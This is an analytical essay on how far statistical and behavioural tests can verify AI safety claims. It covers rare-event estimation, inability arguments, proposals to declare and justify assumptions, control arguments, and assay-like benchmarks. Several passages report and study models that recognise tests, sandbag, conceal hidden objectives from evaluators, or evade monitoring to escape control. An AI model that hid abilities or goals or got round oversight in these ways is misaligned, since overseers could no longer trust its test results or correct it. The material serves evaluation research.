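Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the difficulty, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time between failures rose by a factor of 3.7 between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose by a factor of almost 12.

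Declared rates for AI models are usually far less ambitious than 1 in a billion. A developer can also run many copies of a model at once, so producing 300,000 outputs may take only hours. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing can work for a slow system that testers can run much faster than in normal use, but pointed out that somebody also has to judge whether each answer is correct. For a language model, judging the answers usually takes more work than producing them. Their result therefore doesn't rule out checking a rate of 1 in 100,000, but it does apply to a claim that a model will cause at most one catastrophe in a billion uses.

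A developer might try to avoid a large test by multiplying rates measured in smaller ones. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1 request in 1,000 and a separate filter misses 1 harmful answer in 100, multiplying gives a combined rate of 1 in 100,000. That is correct only if the filter misses this model's harmful answers no more often than it missed those in its own test. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which different teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several programs together improved reliability, but by much less than if the programs had failed independently, partly because an input that is hard for one program tends to be hard for the others. Similarly, a disguised request could both draw a harmful answer from a model and get that answer past the filter.

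A good record with earlier products adds some evidence, but not much. Under a simple Bayesian calculation, a company whose method has succeeded in all n past projects has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding in the next one. After eight successes that is only 90%, even if all nine projects are equally difficult.

Another response is to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to claim an extremely low failure rate for one component. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that barred safety analyses from assuming that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

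### What breaks the calculation

Repeated tests on the same material don't count as independent trials. Suppose a tester has a model summarize each of 3,000 hospital records 100 times, producing 300,000 summaries. If errors depend entirely on the record, so that all 100 summaries of a difficult record are wrong, the tester effectively has 3,000 trials. Finding no errors then supports an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the error rate for other records, instead of 1 in 100,000.

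*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarises a publication on statistical models for AI evaluation. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test includes only some of those questions, so two models may differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population. Even a perfect score on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions would only show that the error rate on similar questions is below about 1.5%.

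NIST applied generalized linear mixed models, which separate differences between questions from a model's inconsistency on the same question, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Two groups of tasks had almost the same average score, about 83%, but the language models answered individual questions about tables more consistently than questions about logical fallacies. Repeating each question would therefore add less information for the tables than for the fallacies, while new questions would be more useful for the tables. The method can give narrower intervals than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions about the data. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on the agency's draft voluntary guidance for automated benchmark tests.

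Test inputs can also differ from those met in use, as OpenAI's did for Astra, and Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. The effect can be very large for language models. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to break the target models' safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. That was the worst of the 25 rewordings, not a typical change, but it shows that a model with a clean record on one wording may still fail often on another.

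Changing the model version can invalidate a test. Suppose a tester finds one error in 300,000 outputs and the developer retrains the model to remove it. The other 299,999 outputs came from the old model, so they can't be counted when applying the rule of three to the new one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no fixed limit to how much worse a bad fix can make software, and that the only direct way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the new version for a long time. They also cite evidence that in some large systems, another fix eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

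### Estimating rare behaviour from fewer samples

Several recent methods are designed to reduce the number of trials needed by using information that a simple count of errors leaves out. For example, a model may refuse two harmful requests but come much closer to answering one of them.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast how likely the worst request in a much larger set is to produce an unwanted behaviour. For each request in the test, they estimate p, the probability that it produces the behaviour. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. They assume that the upper tail of the scores follows a Gumbel distribution, one of the three shapes that extreme value theory allows, so the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They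 fit this line to the ten scores and extend it to estimate the highest p in the larger set.

Researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability that any single request in a new set of 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

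A developer can use these results as a warning that a rare failure is likely to appear after release, but they are too imprecise to check most declared limits. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and each relied on only ten scores. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute, instead of the probability of any harmful answer. The method requires test requests to come from the same population as later ones, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may change their requests in response to the model. They also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude.

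Angell and colleagues instead make harmful answers more common during the test, then correct for this. They alter the model's internal activations to make it behave less safely, sample answers from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. If the altered model was 1,000 times as likely to give a particular answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of an answer. This technique, called importance sampling, produced estimates that matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 for a single request from 500 samples.

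The direct counts used for comparison had 10,000 samples per request. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, that would produce about ten harmful answers, so even the direct count could be wrong by almost a factor of two. No direct count was available to confirm estimates near 1 in 10 million.

Rare-event methods can also fail in ways that make a model look safer than it is. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared several methods on very small models, with true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. An older method that worked on the model's internal activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method had less bias and often did better when they penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, but the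 older method could do better when they penalised underestimates more heavily. A regulator worried about catastrophe might reasonably choose the older method because it tends to overestimate.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, note that reliably estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 by direct sampling may take about a million samples. This is more than the 300,000 required by the rule of three because estimating the rate requires seeing several errors, not just showing that the rate is below a limit. Their method pauses the model partway through its answers and uses more of the remaining computation on those that seem more likely to lead to the rare event.

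For example, suppose a tester starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them look dangerous. The tester makes a total of 50 copies of those two beginnings and gives each copy a weight of 0.0004, which keeps their combined weight at 0.02. If five of the completed copies are harmful and no other answer is, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the tester groups the answers, although a poor grouping can make individual estimates vary widely.

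All three 2026 methods use a model's internal activations, at least in their main versions. A developer or an outside tester with access to the weights can use them. Customers and regulators who can only send requests and read the answers have to count errors directly or rely on forecasts from repeated sampling, which Jones and colleagues tried on a smaller scale.

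## What tests of outputs can show about hidden or absent properties

A count of errors can support a low declared error rate, but developers also declare that a model lacks some property entirely. They may claim that it can't help anyone build a biological weapon, that it has no hidden objective (a goal it pursues without revealing it), or that it won't escape human control. One clear success in a test shows that a model has a capability, but a failure shows only that it didn't succeed that time. Concluding that it can't succeed requires several assumptions.

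### From a failed test to a missing ability

Suppose a developer declares that its model can't break into a hospital's computer network without human help. Testers give the model 40 hacking exercises and it solves none. Even if the exercises are treated as a random sample, this result only rules out a success rate above about 7% on similar exercises. Getting from there to the declaration about hospitals takes an argument with five steps.

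| Step in the argument | What it assumes | How the assumption could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model solved no exercises, so it can't solve them | The testers got its best performance | Better prompts or further training would have led to a success, or the model held back |
| It can't solve the exercises, so it can't carry out the attacks the testers had in mind | Those attacks require the skills in the exercises | The model exploits a badly configured server and never needs those skills |
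| It can't carry out those attacks, so it can't carry out any attack | The testers thought of every kind of attack | The model persuades an employee to reveal a password |
| It can't attack a hospital now, so it won't be able to next year | Nobody will make it more capable | A customer connects it to new hacking tools |
| The tested model can't do it, so the model on sale can't | They are the same model | The developer updates the model without an announcement |

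The first four steps come from the "inability argument" in *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to building structured arguments that an AI system is safe. The fifth is also hard to check. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not confirm, from public documents and ordinary access, that a provider was serving the model it had evaluated.

If a reviewer gave each of the five assumptions a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold would be 59%. The other 41% is the chance that at least one assumption fails, not the chance that the model is dangerous. If one does fail, the exercises leave open whether the model is dangerous.

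Testers can strengthen the first step by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on human demonstrations of the exercises. If the model still fails, it is more likely to be unable to do them. *Safety Cases* warns that this result can also mislead. The model might be able to solve the exercises by a different method from the one demonstrated, the demonstrations might be too few or too similar, the training might fail for technical reasons, or a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training.

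Another safeguard is a margin of safety, which testers measure with easier versions of the task. A model that can't get into a practice computer even with hints is further from being able to attack a hospital than one that fails only at the last stage of the attack. A wide margin allows for small mistakes in elicitation and modest improvements after release. It gives less protection against a model that deliberately underperforms, which could fail the easier versions too.

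### The proposal to declare and justify assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that regulators should make developers state and defend the assumptions behind tests of their models. The paper names three for tests of existing models: evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, success at the proxy tasks is necessary for success at the dangerous ones, and evaluators have adequately brought out the model's capabilities.

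Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify all three when the danger is misuse by people. Evaluators then only have to match the attackers, and the developer can give the evaluators an advantage by letting them fine-tune a version of the model that has had no safety training, while the public gets only a monitored service. Matching a hostile state would be much harder.

If the danger is that the model acts on its own, evaluators have no human attacker to use as a benchmark. They have to get close to the true limit of what the model can do, and the model may find methods that no human would think of or that don't require the tested skills. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions in this case.

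Developers also use tests to decide whether the next model will be safe to train. They look for precursors, simpler abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this approach:

- The evaluators have foreseen the threats that the next model could pose.
- Their proxy tasks measure the precursors.
- The precursors have to appear before the dangerous ability.
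- The evaluators can elicit the precursors.
- The gap between precursor and danger is large enough for a test to fall inside it.
- The developer tracks everything that makes models more capable.
- Its forecasts are accurate.

They consider tracking feasible, at least if developers have to report honestly, but they find no rigorous justification at present for several of the others. One example is the gap between a dangerous ability and its precursor. Suppose a developer runs its tests each time it doubles the computing power used in training. If the precursor appears just after one test and the dangerous ability needs only 50% more computing power, the model will already be dangerous at the next test. Nobody can yet predict how large such a gap will be, or whether there will be one.

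Under the proposal, developers would publish their assumptions and justifications, except where publication would help attackers, and outside experts would review them. Development would stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. The disclosure requirement is modest and would let readers of a system card see what a reported failure depends on. The requirement to stop is far stricter, because for high-risk systems the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently show this for several of the assumptions. Applied literally, the rule would halt any project that relied on those. Barnett and Thiergart still recommend running the tests, provided that nobody presents the results as proof of safety.

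*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) illustrates what such a disclosure could look like. It works through a safety case for a company called RobotCorp and lists the objections to it. One is that tools, memory and accumulated context might make the deployed model better at acting unnoticed than the tested one. Another is that two of the supporting claims rely on the same kind of proxy test, so neither independently confirms the other. Many of the objections would defeat a case that relied only on the model being unable to cause harm. They weaken this case less because it relies mostly on control, meaning safeguards intended to prevent harm even if the model is capable of causing it.

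A declaration that a model won't escape human control can be partly a claim about the developer's safeguards. To check that part, testers assume the model is hostile and look for ways it could get past the monitoring. They have some advantages over the model, since they know the safeguards and can try repeatedly. *Safety Cases* acknowledges that they might still miss the plans of a model that plans better than they do.

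Developers will probably need control arguments more often. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, and that later ones would do so less as models passed the capability thresholds. OpenAI can already no longer make an inability argument for Astra in cybersecurity, because it rated the model "Critical".

### When the model recognises the test

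Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may mention this in the reasoning they write before answering. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported on an experimental training run that was part of the development of OpenAI's o3. In tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of samples in which the model's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the run. In capability tests, the share stayed at zero. OpenAI later explained in a post that this stage of training focused on capabilities and came before any safety training.

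Testers could discard the samples that mention a test, but Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn asked in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), how far anyone could trust the remaining 80%. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK's AI Security Institute. The newer model identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for the older one, but it mentioned them spontaneously only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0%.

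A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. Covert misbehaviour increased when Apollo and OpenAI removed remarks about tests from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks. Yet in many of the alignment tests from the o3 run, misbehaviour stayed high or increased during training even though the model reasoned more about how it was being graded. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study of models with published weights that found recognition had little causal effect on behaviour, and another in which recognition raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate.

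The more often a model with a dangerous ability would hide it, the less a passing result shows that the ability is absent. In this invented example, a reviewer starts out believing there is a 10% chance that the model has the ability. A model that has it and doesn't hide it fails the safety test 90% of the time, and a model without it always passes.

| How often a capable model hides the ability | Chance that a capable model passes | Reviewer's belief that the model is capable, after a pass |
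|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 1.1% |
| Half the time | 55% | 5.8% |
| Always | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the reviewer learns nothing from the pass. A failed safety test would still be informative, because a model can't demonstrate an ability it lacks.

More realistic tests can make it harder for models to recognize that they are being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that in simulations of ordinary use, three measures of test recognition for GPT-5.2 were within 2.6 times their levels in real use. Tests of dangerous situations are harder to disguise. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

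### The case against relying on behaviour

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) base their argument in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* on the case in the table's last row. Laws and policies increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and won't escape control, but most assessors can only observe what it does under test. A model that conceals an objective throughout testing can produce the same record as a model that has none, in which case the record gives no reason to believe one explanation over the other.

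In Bayesian terms, a clean record changes the odds of a hidden objective as follows:

odds after the tests = odds before × P(clean record | hidden objective) / P(clean record | no hidden objective)

If concealment is perfect, both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change, however many tests are run. This differs from checking a low error rate, which takes large samples but where more trials always lower the upper bound on the rate. Better elicitation doesn't help either if the model still conceals the objective.

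Imperfect concealment is easier to detect. If a model revealed its objective in 1 test in 100, independently each time, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests undetected. Output tests can therefore catch a deceptive model that sometimes reveals its objective. But nobody knows how reliably a deceptive model would conceal its objective, so these tests can't put a limit on the remaining risk.

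Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. xAI's limit on restricted questions was fragile because the question set was internal, so outsiders couldn't reproduce the check. A claim that a model has no hidden objectives is fragile if it is supported only by clean transcripts, because they are the wrong kind of evidence.

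Seth and Sankarapu still accept that output tests are enough to show that a capability is present and to set bounds on bias or on robustness to specified inputs. They answer the objection that regulators approve aircraft and medical devices on the basis of probabilities by saying that engineers understand comparatively well how those products can fail.

Their evidence about the law is weaker than their logical argument. They surveyed 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks and concluded that none matches its demands to the access independent assessors have. But they checked only four against the original text, and they admit that many deliberately ask for a documented process rather than proof of a result. If a law requires a developer only to assess a risk and report its findings, the developer can comply without proving that the risk is absent. The mismatch arises when a regulator or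 developer treats the report as that proof.

As a remedy, Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a property in the model's activations. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If only 1 answer in 1,000 were deceptive, about ten of every eleven flags would be false alarms. The researchers also knew which answers were deceptive, and a real hidden objective might look different inside the model.

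In the proposed pilot, a developer would supply a probe, an experiment showing which internal components produce the behaviour, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would try to reproduce all three in a secure computing environment and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller experiments practical for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but do not yet consider the full set practical for the largest models.

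The pilot would accept only claims that a verifier can decide on a separate set of test cases, such as "the model refuses detailed help with bioweapons". Someone would first have to translate the claims that motivate the pilot, such as "no hidden objectives", into that form. Seth and Sankarapu concede that a probe might give reproducible results without detecting the mechanism that matters for safety. They regard this as the strongest objection to their proposal, and answer that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

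### Approving a use instead of a model

*The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous NeurIPS 2026 submission, answers the same difficulty differently, though it doesn't cite Seth and Sankarapu. It argues that regulators should approve a particular use of a model, and can do so without fully understanding how the model works. Hospitals, for example, let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons' brains reach decisions. They rely on exams, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability and the power to withdraw permission.

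The argument for approving individual uses is that performance varies sharply between similar tasks. In one experiment, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex management problem correctly. *The Checking Problem* (2026) cites a study of AI in regulated firms in which one model scored 0.927 across all the workflows tested but only 0.319 on reconciling accounts.

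*The Open-Box Fallacy* sets six conditions for approval: a defined scope of use, outputs that someone independent can check, monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. Each condition scores 1 or 0, and the lowest score is the overall result, so a hospital tool that meets only five conditions fails. If nobody can check the outputs, the model may not make consequential decisions on its own, though it may still assist a person who takes responsibility.

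The paper also disputes how much an assessor gains by examining a model's internals. It cites a clinical study that found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well a model's internal activations revealed hazards and how well its outputs reflected them. This gap supports the view that detecting a problem doesn't mean anyone can correct it. But it also supports Seth and Sankarapu, because an assessor who saw only the outputs would have missed much of what the activations revealed.

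The two papers are closer on hidden objectives than their titles suggest. *The Open-Box Fallacy* accepts that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and that it is necessary where no other evidence is reliable. The papers differ mainly over what a regulator should ask. For example, a regulator can approve the use of a model to draft discharge letters without settling whether the model has hidden objectives, provided that a doctor checks every letter, any harm would have to pass through a letter, and the doctor would notice it. That approval would not support a general declaration that the model has no hidden objectives.

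The comparison with surgeons is weakest for catastrophic harm. A hospital can suspend a surgeon after a few bad operations, but withdrawing a model after it has helped someone release a pathogen is too late to prevent the harm. Even in medicine, monitoring after release is often missing. A review cited by *The Open-Box Fallacy* found that only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had documents that included a prospective study of performance after release.

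### The case for deeper access

Outside assessors usually have black-box access, meaning they can send requests and read the answers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares this to doing biology without a microscope. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two deeper levels. Grey-box access adds limited views of the model's internals and lets assessors fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access adds full views of the internals and more control over training.

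Deeper access could help assessors check several of the assumptions behind the hospital example. They can fine-tune the model to test whether the developer's elicitation was good enough. The probabilities that the model assigns to possible words can show how close it came to a dangerous answer, which a refusal alone does not show. A version without safety training, which developers can provide even under black-box access, helps assessors distinguish a model that refuses to answer from one that can't. With details of the tools available after release, assessors can judge whether they are testing the system that customers will use.

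These methods are better at finding a hidden ability than at proving there is none. If assessors search a model's internals and find nothing, they still have to show that their methods would have found a hidden ability if it existed, just as testers do after a failed exercise. Deeper access makes this easier because assessors can plant a known ability or objective in a copy of the model and see whether their methods detect it.

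The main drawback of giving assessors deeper access to a model is the security risk. Word probabilities can reveal details of the model's design, and a malicious assessor could use a version without safeguards to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and interfaces that keep the model on the developer's servers. Other industries already use many of these precautions. Some newer technical protections, such as secure enclaves, are not yet efficient enough for assessors to rely on with very large models.

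Time limits what assessors can do at any level of access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, assessors can usually find obvious weaknesses but can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. But over a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version the assessors never tested.

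## Assay-style tests that have been proposed and tried

In the 1890s, drug makers had to declare the strength of a medicine that nobody could measure chemically, so they compared each batch with a fixed sample. AI testers have tried similar comparisons, as well as fixed tests of a model's behaviour, its capability and how much it helps people.

### Biological standardisation

Diphtheria antitoxin was a medicine made from the serum of horses that had been given repeated doses of diphtheria toxin. Batches differed greatly in strength, and chemists could not isolate the active substance. The available test was to mix the serum with toxin, inject the mixture into a guinea pig and see whether the animal survived.

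At first, one unit of strength meant the amount of serum that protected a guinea pig against 100 lethal doses of toxin. The German physician Paul Ehrlich found that toxin became less lethal in storage but kept its ability to bind antitoxin. A hundred lethal doses of old toxin therefore used up more antitoxin, so the same serum looked weaker.

In 1897 Ehrlich tied the unit to a reference preparation, a batch of dried antitoxin that he kept in a vacuum, cold and dark. A stated weight of it contained one unit by definition. Checking a new serum then took three steps:

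1. Mix one unit of the reference with increasing amounts of toxin, and find the smallest amount that still kills a guinea pig of standard weight within four days.
2. Mix that amount of toxin with different amounts of the new serum.
3. Find the amount of new serum that gives the same result. That amount contains one unit, so if it is 0.01 millilitres, the serum has 100 units per millilitre.

The age of the toxin and the sensitivity of the local guinea pigs affected the results for both the reference and the maker's product, so their effects largely cancelled out. Any laboratory with some of the reference could check a maker's label. In the 1920s the League of Nations' health organisation adopted the unit internationally, and a Danish institute distributed the reference.

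The method works only if the new serum behaves like a stronger or weaker version of the reference. If a serum were twice as strong as the reference in guinea pigs but five times as strong in rabbits, no single number would describe its strength.

### Could a model serve as the reference?

A reference model would be a fixed model that every tester runs alongside the new one, with the same inputs, harness and grader. In some ways it would be better than dried serum, because a file of weights doesn't decay and testers can copy it without using it up. Its weights would have to be published or stored by a trusted body, since a company can change or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers.

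The comparison would cancel some of the grader's mistakes but not others. Suppose the new model makes 2 real errors per 10,000 answers and the reference makes 1. If the grader misses a fifth of the errors from both models, it counts 1.6 and 0.8, and the ratio is still 2. If it catches every error but raises 10 false alarms per 10,000 answers for each model, it counts 12 and 11, and the new model looks only 9% worse.

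A larger difficulty is that one model is rarely a stronger or weaker version of another. In the invented refusal figures for HarmBench, Model A refused direct requests 1.2 times as often as Model B, but copyright requests only a third as often. A reference model could therefore support a narrow declaration, such as "makes no more dosage errors than the reference on these records", but not a general rating of safety.

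Developers already use a similar method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes relative capability assessments, which compare a new model with one the developer has already evaluated. The new model passes if it is broadly less capable than a model that was safe enough without safeguards. It can also pass if it is about as capable as a model that was safe with particular safeguards and the developer will apply similar ones. The Forum advises testers to prompt both models the same way, check that test questions haven't leaked into the training data, and find out whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance.

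A relative result depends on the earlier judgement about the older model. Small increases can add up if each model only has to be similar to the previous one. After ten increases of 10% on some scale, the latest model would be about 2.6 times as capable as the first. Ehrlich's method avoided this by comparing against the same preparation each time. Comparison with an older model can also miss new kinds of ability. The Forum says that abilities such as using a computer may need a separate assessment even if the new model scores lower on the usual benchmarks.

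### Short, fixed tests of behaviour

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) compares many models with one another instead of choosing one as the reference. Each test gives every model on the panel the same frozen stimulus, an unchanging prompt or short script. Most of the tests cost a few cents per model, and the one for coding agents costs about two dollars per configuration. The prompts, transcripts and scores are public.

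Parikh scores the results in one of three ways, depending on how much interpretation the behaviour needs:

- For a choice between fixed answers, such as yes or no, a short program matches the reply. Nobody has to judge anything.
- For open-ended replies, a person reads a sample and writes a codebook, which is a list of features such as "warns of the consequence". Language models from several companies apply it to every transcript, and a person codes a separate set without seeing their labels.
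- For coding agents, the test environment records what the agent did, and the score compares that record with what the agent said it did.

The second method depends on how well the models' labels match the person's. Parikh reports this as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In a study of how models behave under social pressure, kappa was 0.80 to 0.87 for the codes behind the main findings, except self-citation, where it was 0.54. That code appears to cover replies where a model refers to its own nature or rules. Parikh's finding that Google's models do this at three times the panel's rate is therefore probably less reliable than his other findings.

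The pressure study tests models in four-turn scenes. In one, a user insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and becomes contemptuous. In another, a user begs for a backdated doctor's note. Of the 38 models, the oldest third gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for those released since mid-2025. How a model stood firm depended more on its developer. Anthropic's models tended to name the user's feeling and offer an alternative, while OpenAI's warned less than the rest.

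Another test asks models to pick a word. Of 44 models, 27 answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries.

Parikh's study of sycophancy shows that changing a single word in a prompt can change a test's result. He asked 45 models about 20 choices between two defensible options, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. He put each question neutrally and then as a statement ending in "right?". The ending raised agreement by up to 32 percentage points in some models and lowered it by up to 32 in others, and newer models tended to resist it. But when he replaced "right?" with "maybe?", agreement rose above the neutral level in all 45 models, by 19.6 points on average. A developer could use the "right?" results to support a claim that its new model isn't sycophantic, and a critic could use the "maybe?" results to dispute it. Parikh acknowledges that "maybe?" also makes the statement weaker,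 so the two wordings may not measure quite the same kind of agreement.

In the coding tests, some instructions contradicted the documentation in the agent's own files. Claude Code never followed these without comment in six replies, but OpenAI's Codex did so every time. With so few replies, an agent that never did this in the test could still do it up to 39% of the time, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the instructions without comment in three of six replies in one harness and all six in another. Parikh takes this as a sign that the harness affects behaviour, which is plausible, but chance alone would produce a difference this large about 18% of the time.

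As assays, these tests are strongest in their fixed inputs, grading and scoring, and another tester can rerun them with few resources. They are weaker on precision, especially for the coding agents, and they have no acceptance limits because Parikh was not checking declarations. A developer could set a limit by declaring, for instance, that "right?" changes its model's agreement by less than 5 points on his 20 questions.

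Parikh lists further limits. Each test uses one wording, the public prompts may enter later training data, and companies update their models without notice. Newer models also differ from older ones in size and training, so the trend across generations doesn't show what caused the change.

### Testing models against their makers' written rules

Parikh chose which behaviours to test, whereas Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, took them from the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. Their minimum standard, which they call three-way consistency, is that a developer's model should follow the developer's own rules, as judged by the developer's own model.

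The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers divide a document into statements, such as OpenAI's instruction to be "rationally optimistic".
2. A language model, GPT-4.1 in every case, invents situations that test the statement and writes prompts for them. One situation is a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. A judge rates trial answers from 1 to 5, and the ratings guide two more rounds of invention. The researchers keep 20 prompts per statement.
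3. The model under test answers each prompt.
4. A judge model reads the statement, examples of good and bad answers, and the reply, and decides whether the reply complies.

Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers on 2,360 prompts. The table gives the results for the three developers whose documents they used, with each developer's own model as judge.

| Developer | Document | Statements | Prompts | Answers judged compliant |
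|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's constitution (2023) | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | Model Spec (April 2025) | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google | Rules for the Sparrow chatbot (2022) | 23 | 460 | 64.0% |

Using a developer's own model as the judge makes it harder for the developer to blame a bad result on a rival's grader. A harsh judge also can't explain Google's last place, because its Gemini model was the most lenient of the three judges, while GPT-4.1 was the strictest. Averaging all three judges gave similar scores.

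The ranking is still weak evidence about which company keeps its promises. Sparrow was an earlier research system, so the Google score measures Gemini against rules written for a different chatbot. The three documents also set different requirements, and Ahmed and colleagues themselves expanded the wording and wrote the examples for Anthropic and Google.

The percentages don't estimate how often users see a violation either. The main text describes choosing prompts evenly across the range of judge ratings, while the published algorithm favours prompts that drew low-rated answers. Both methods probably produce a larger share of difficult cases than ordinary traffic contains.

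Some low scores came from problems with the rules. One OpenAI statement requires the model to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and a disclaimer. In one test prompt, a friend was lying unconscious beside a swimming pool with an ambulance on its way, and the user asked for instructions for CPR (chest compressions and rescue breaths). Three models gave them, and every judge marked all three as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues consider the statement at fault, because CPR would help prevent the harm. A rule can therefore be precise enough for a judge to apply and still require the wrong behaviour.

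The researchers checked the judges by asking three paid annotators to label 60 answers. Agreement between annotators and judges was low, with kappa between −0.09 and 0.34, and the annotators agreed with each other no better. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the high share of compliant answers, which does reduce kappa. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

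Suppose two people label the same 60 answers, and each flags 4 as violations, but they have only 1 of those in common. They agree on 54 of the 60, or 90%. Two people who each flagged 4 answers at random would agree on 87.6% on average, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.20.

An overall score can therefore be fairly accurate even when kappa is low. But in this example, the two people agree on only one of the seven answers that either of them flagged. Labels like these would be little help to a customer or regulator who wants to know which answers broke the rules.

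*Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), another study of whether models follow written rules, found better agreement. It compared a model's judgements with those of three expert annotators on 24,720 decisions and found a kappa of 0.86. Both the rules and the annotators were different, so it isn't clear which led to the better agreement.

*SpecEval* has most parts of an assay, including a public set of prompts and judgements, and the whole study cost less than 100 dollars in model use. Its weakest part is the grader. It also has no acceptance limit, because developers don't say what share of answers should comply, so a result of 81.6% can't be classed as a pass or a fail.

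### METR's time horizon

The best-known capability measurement of this kind is METR's time horizon. It expresses how difficult a task a model can complete by how long the same task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects more than 100 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically.
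2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as a 2-hour task. Some tasks have only an estimated time.
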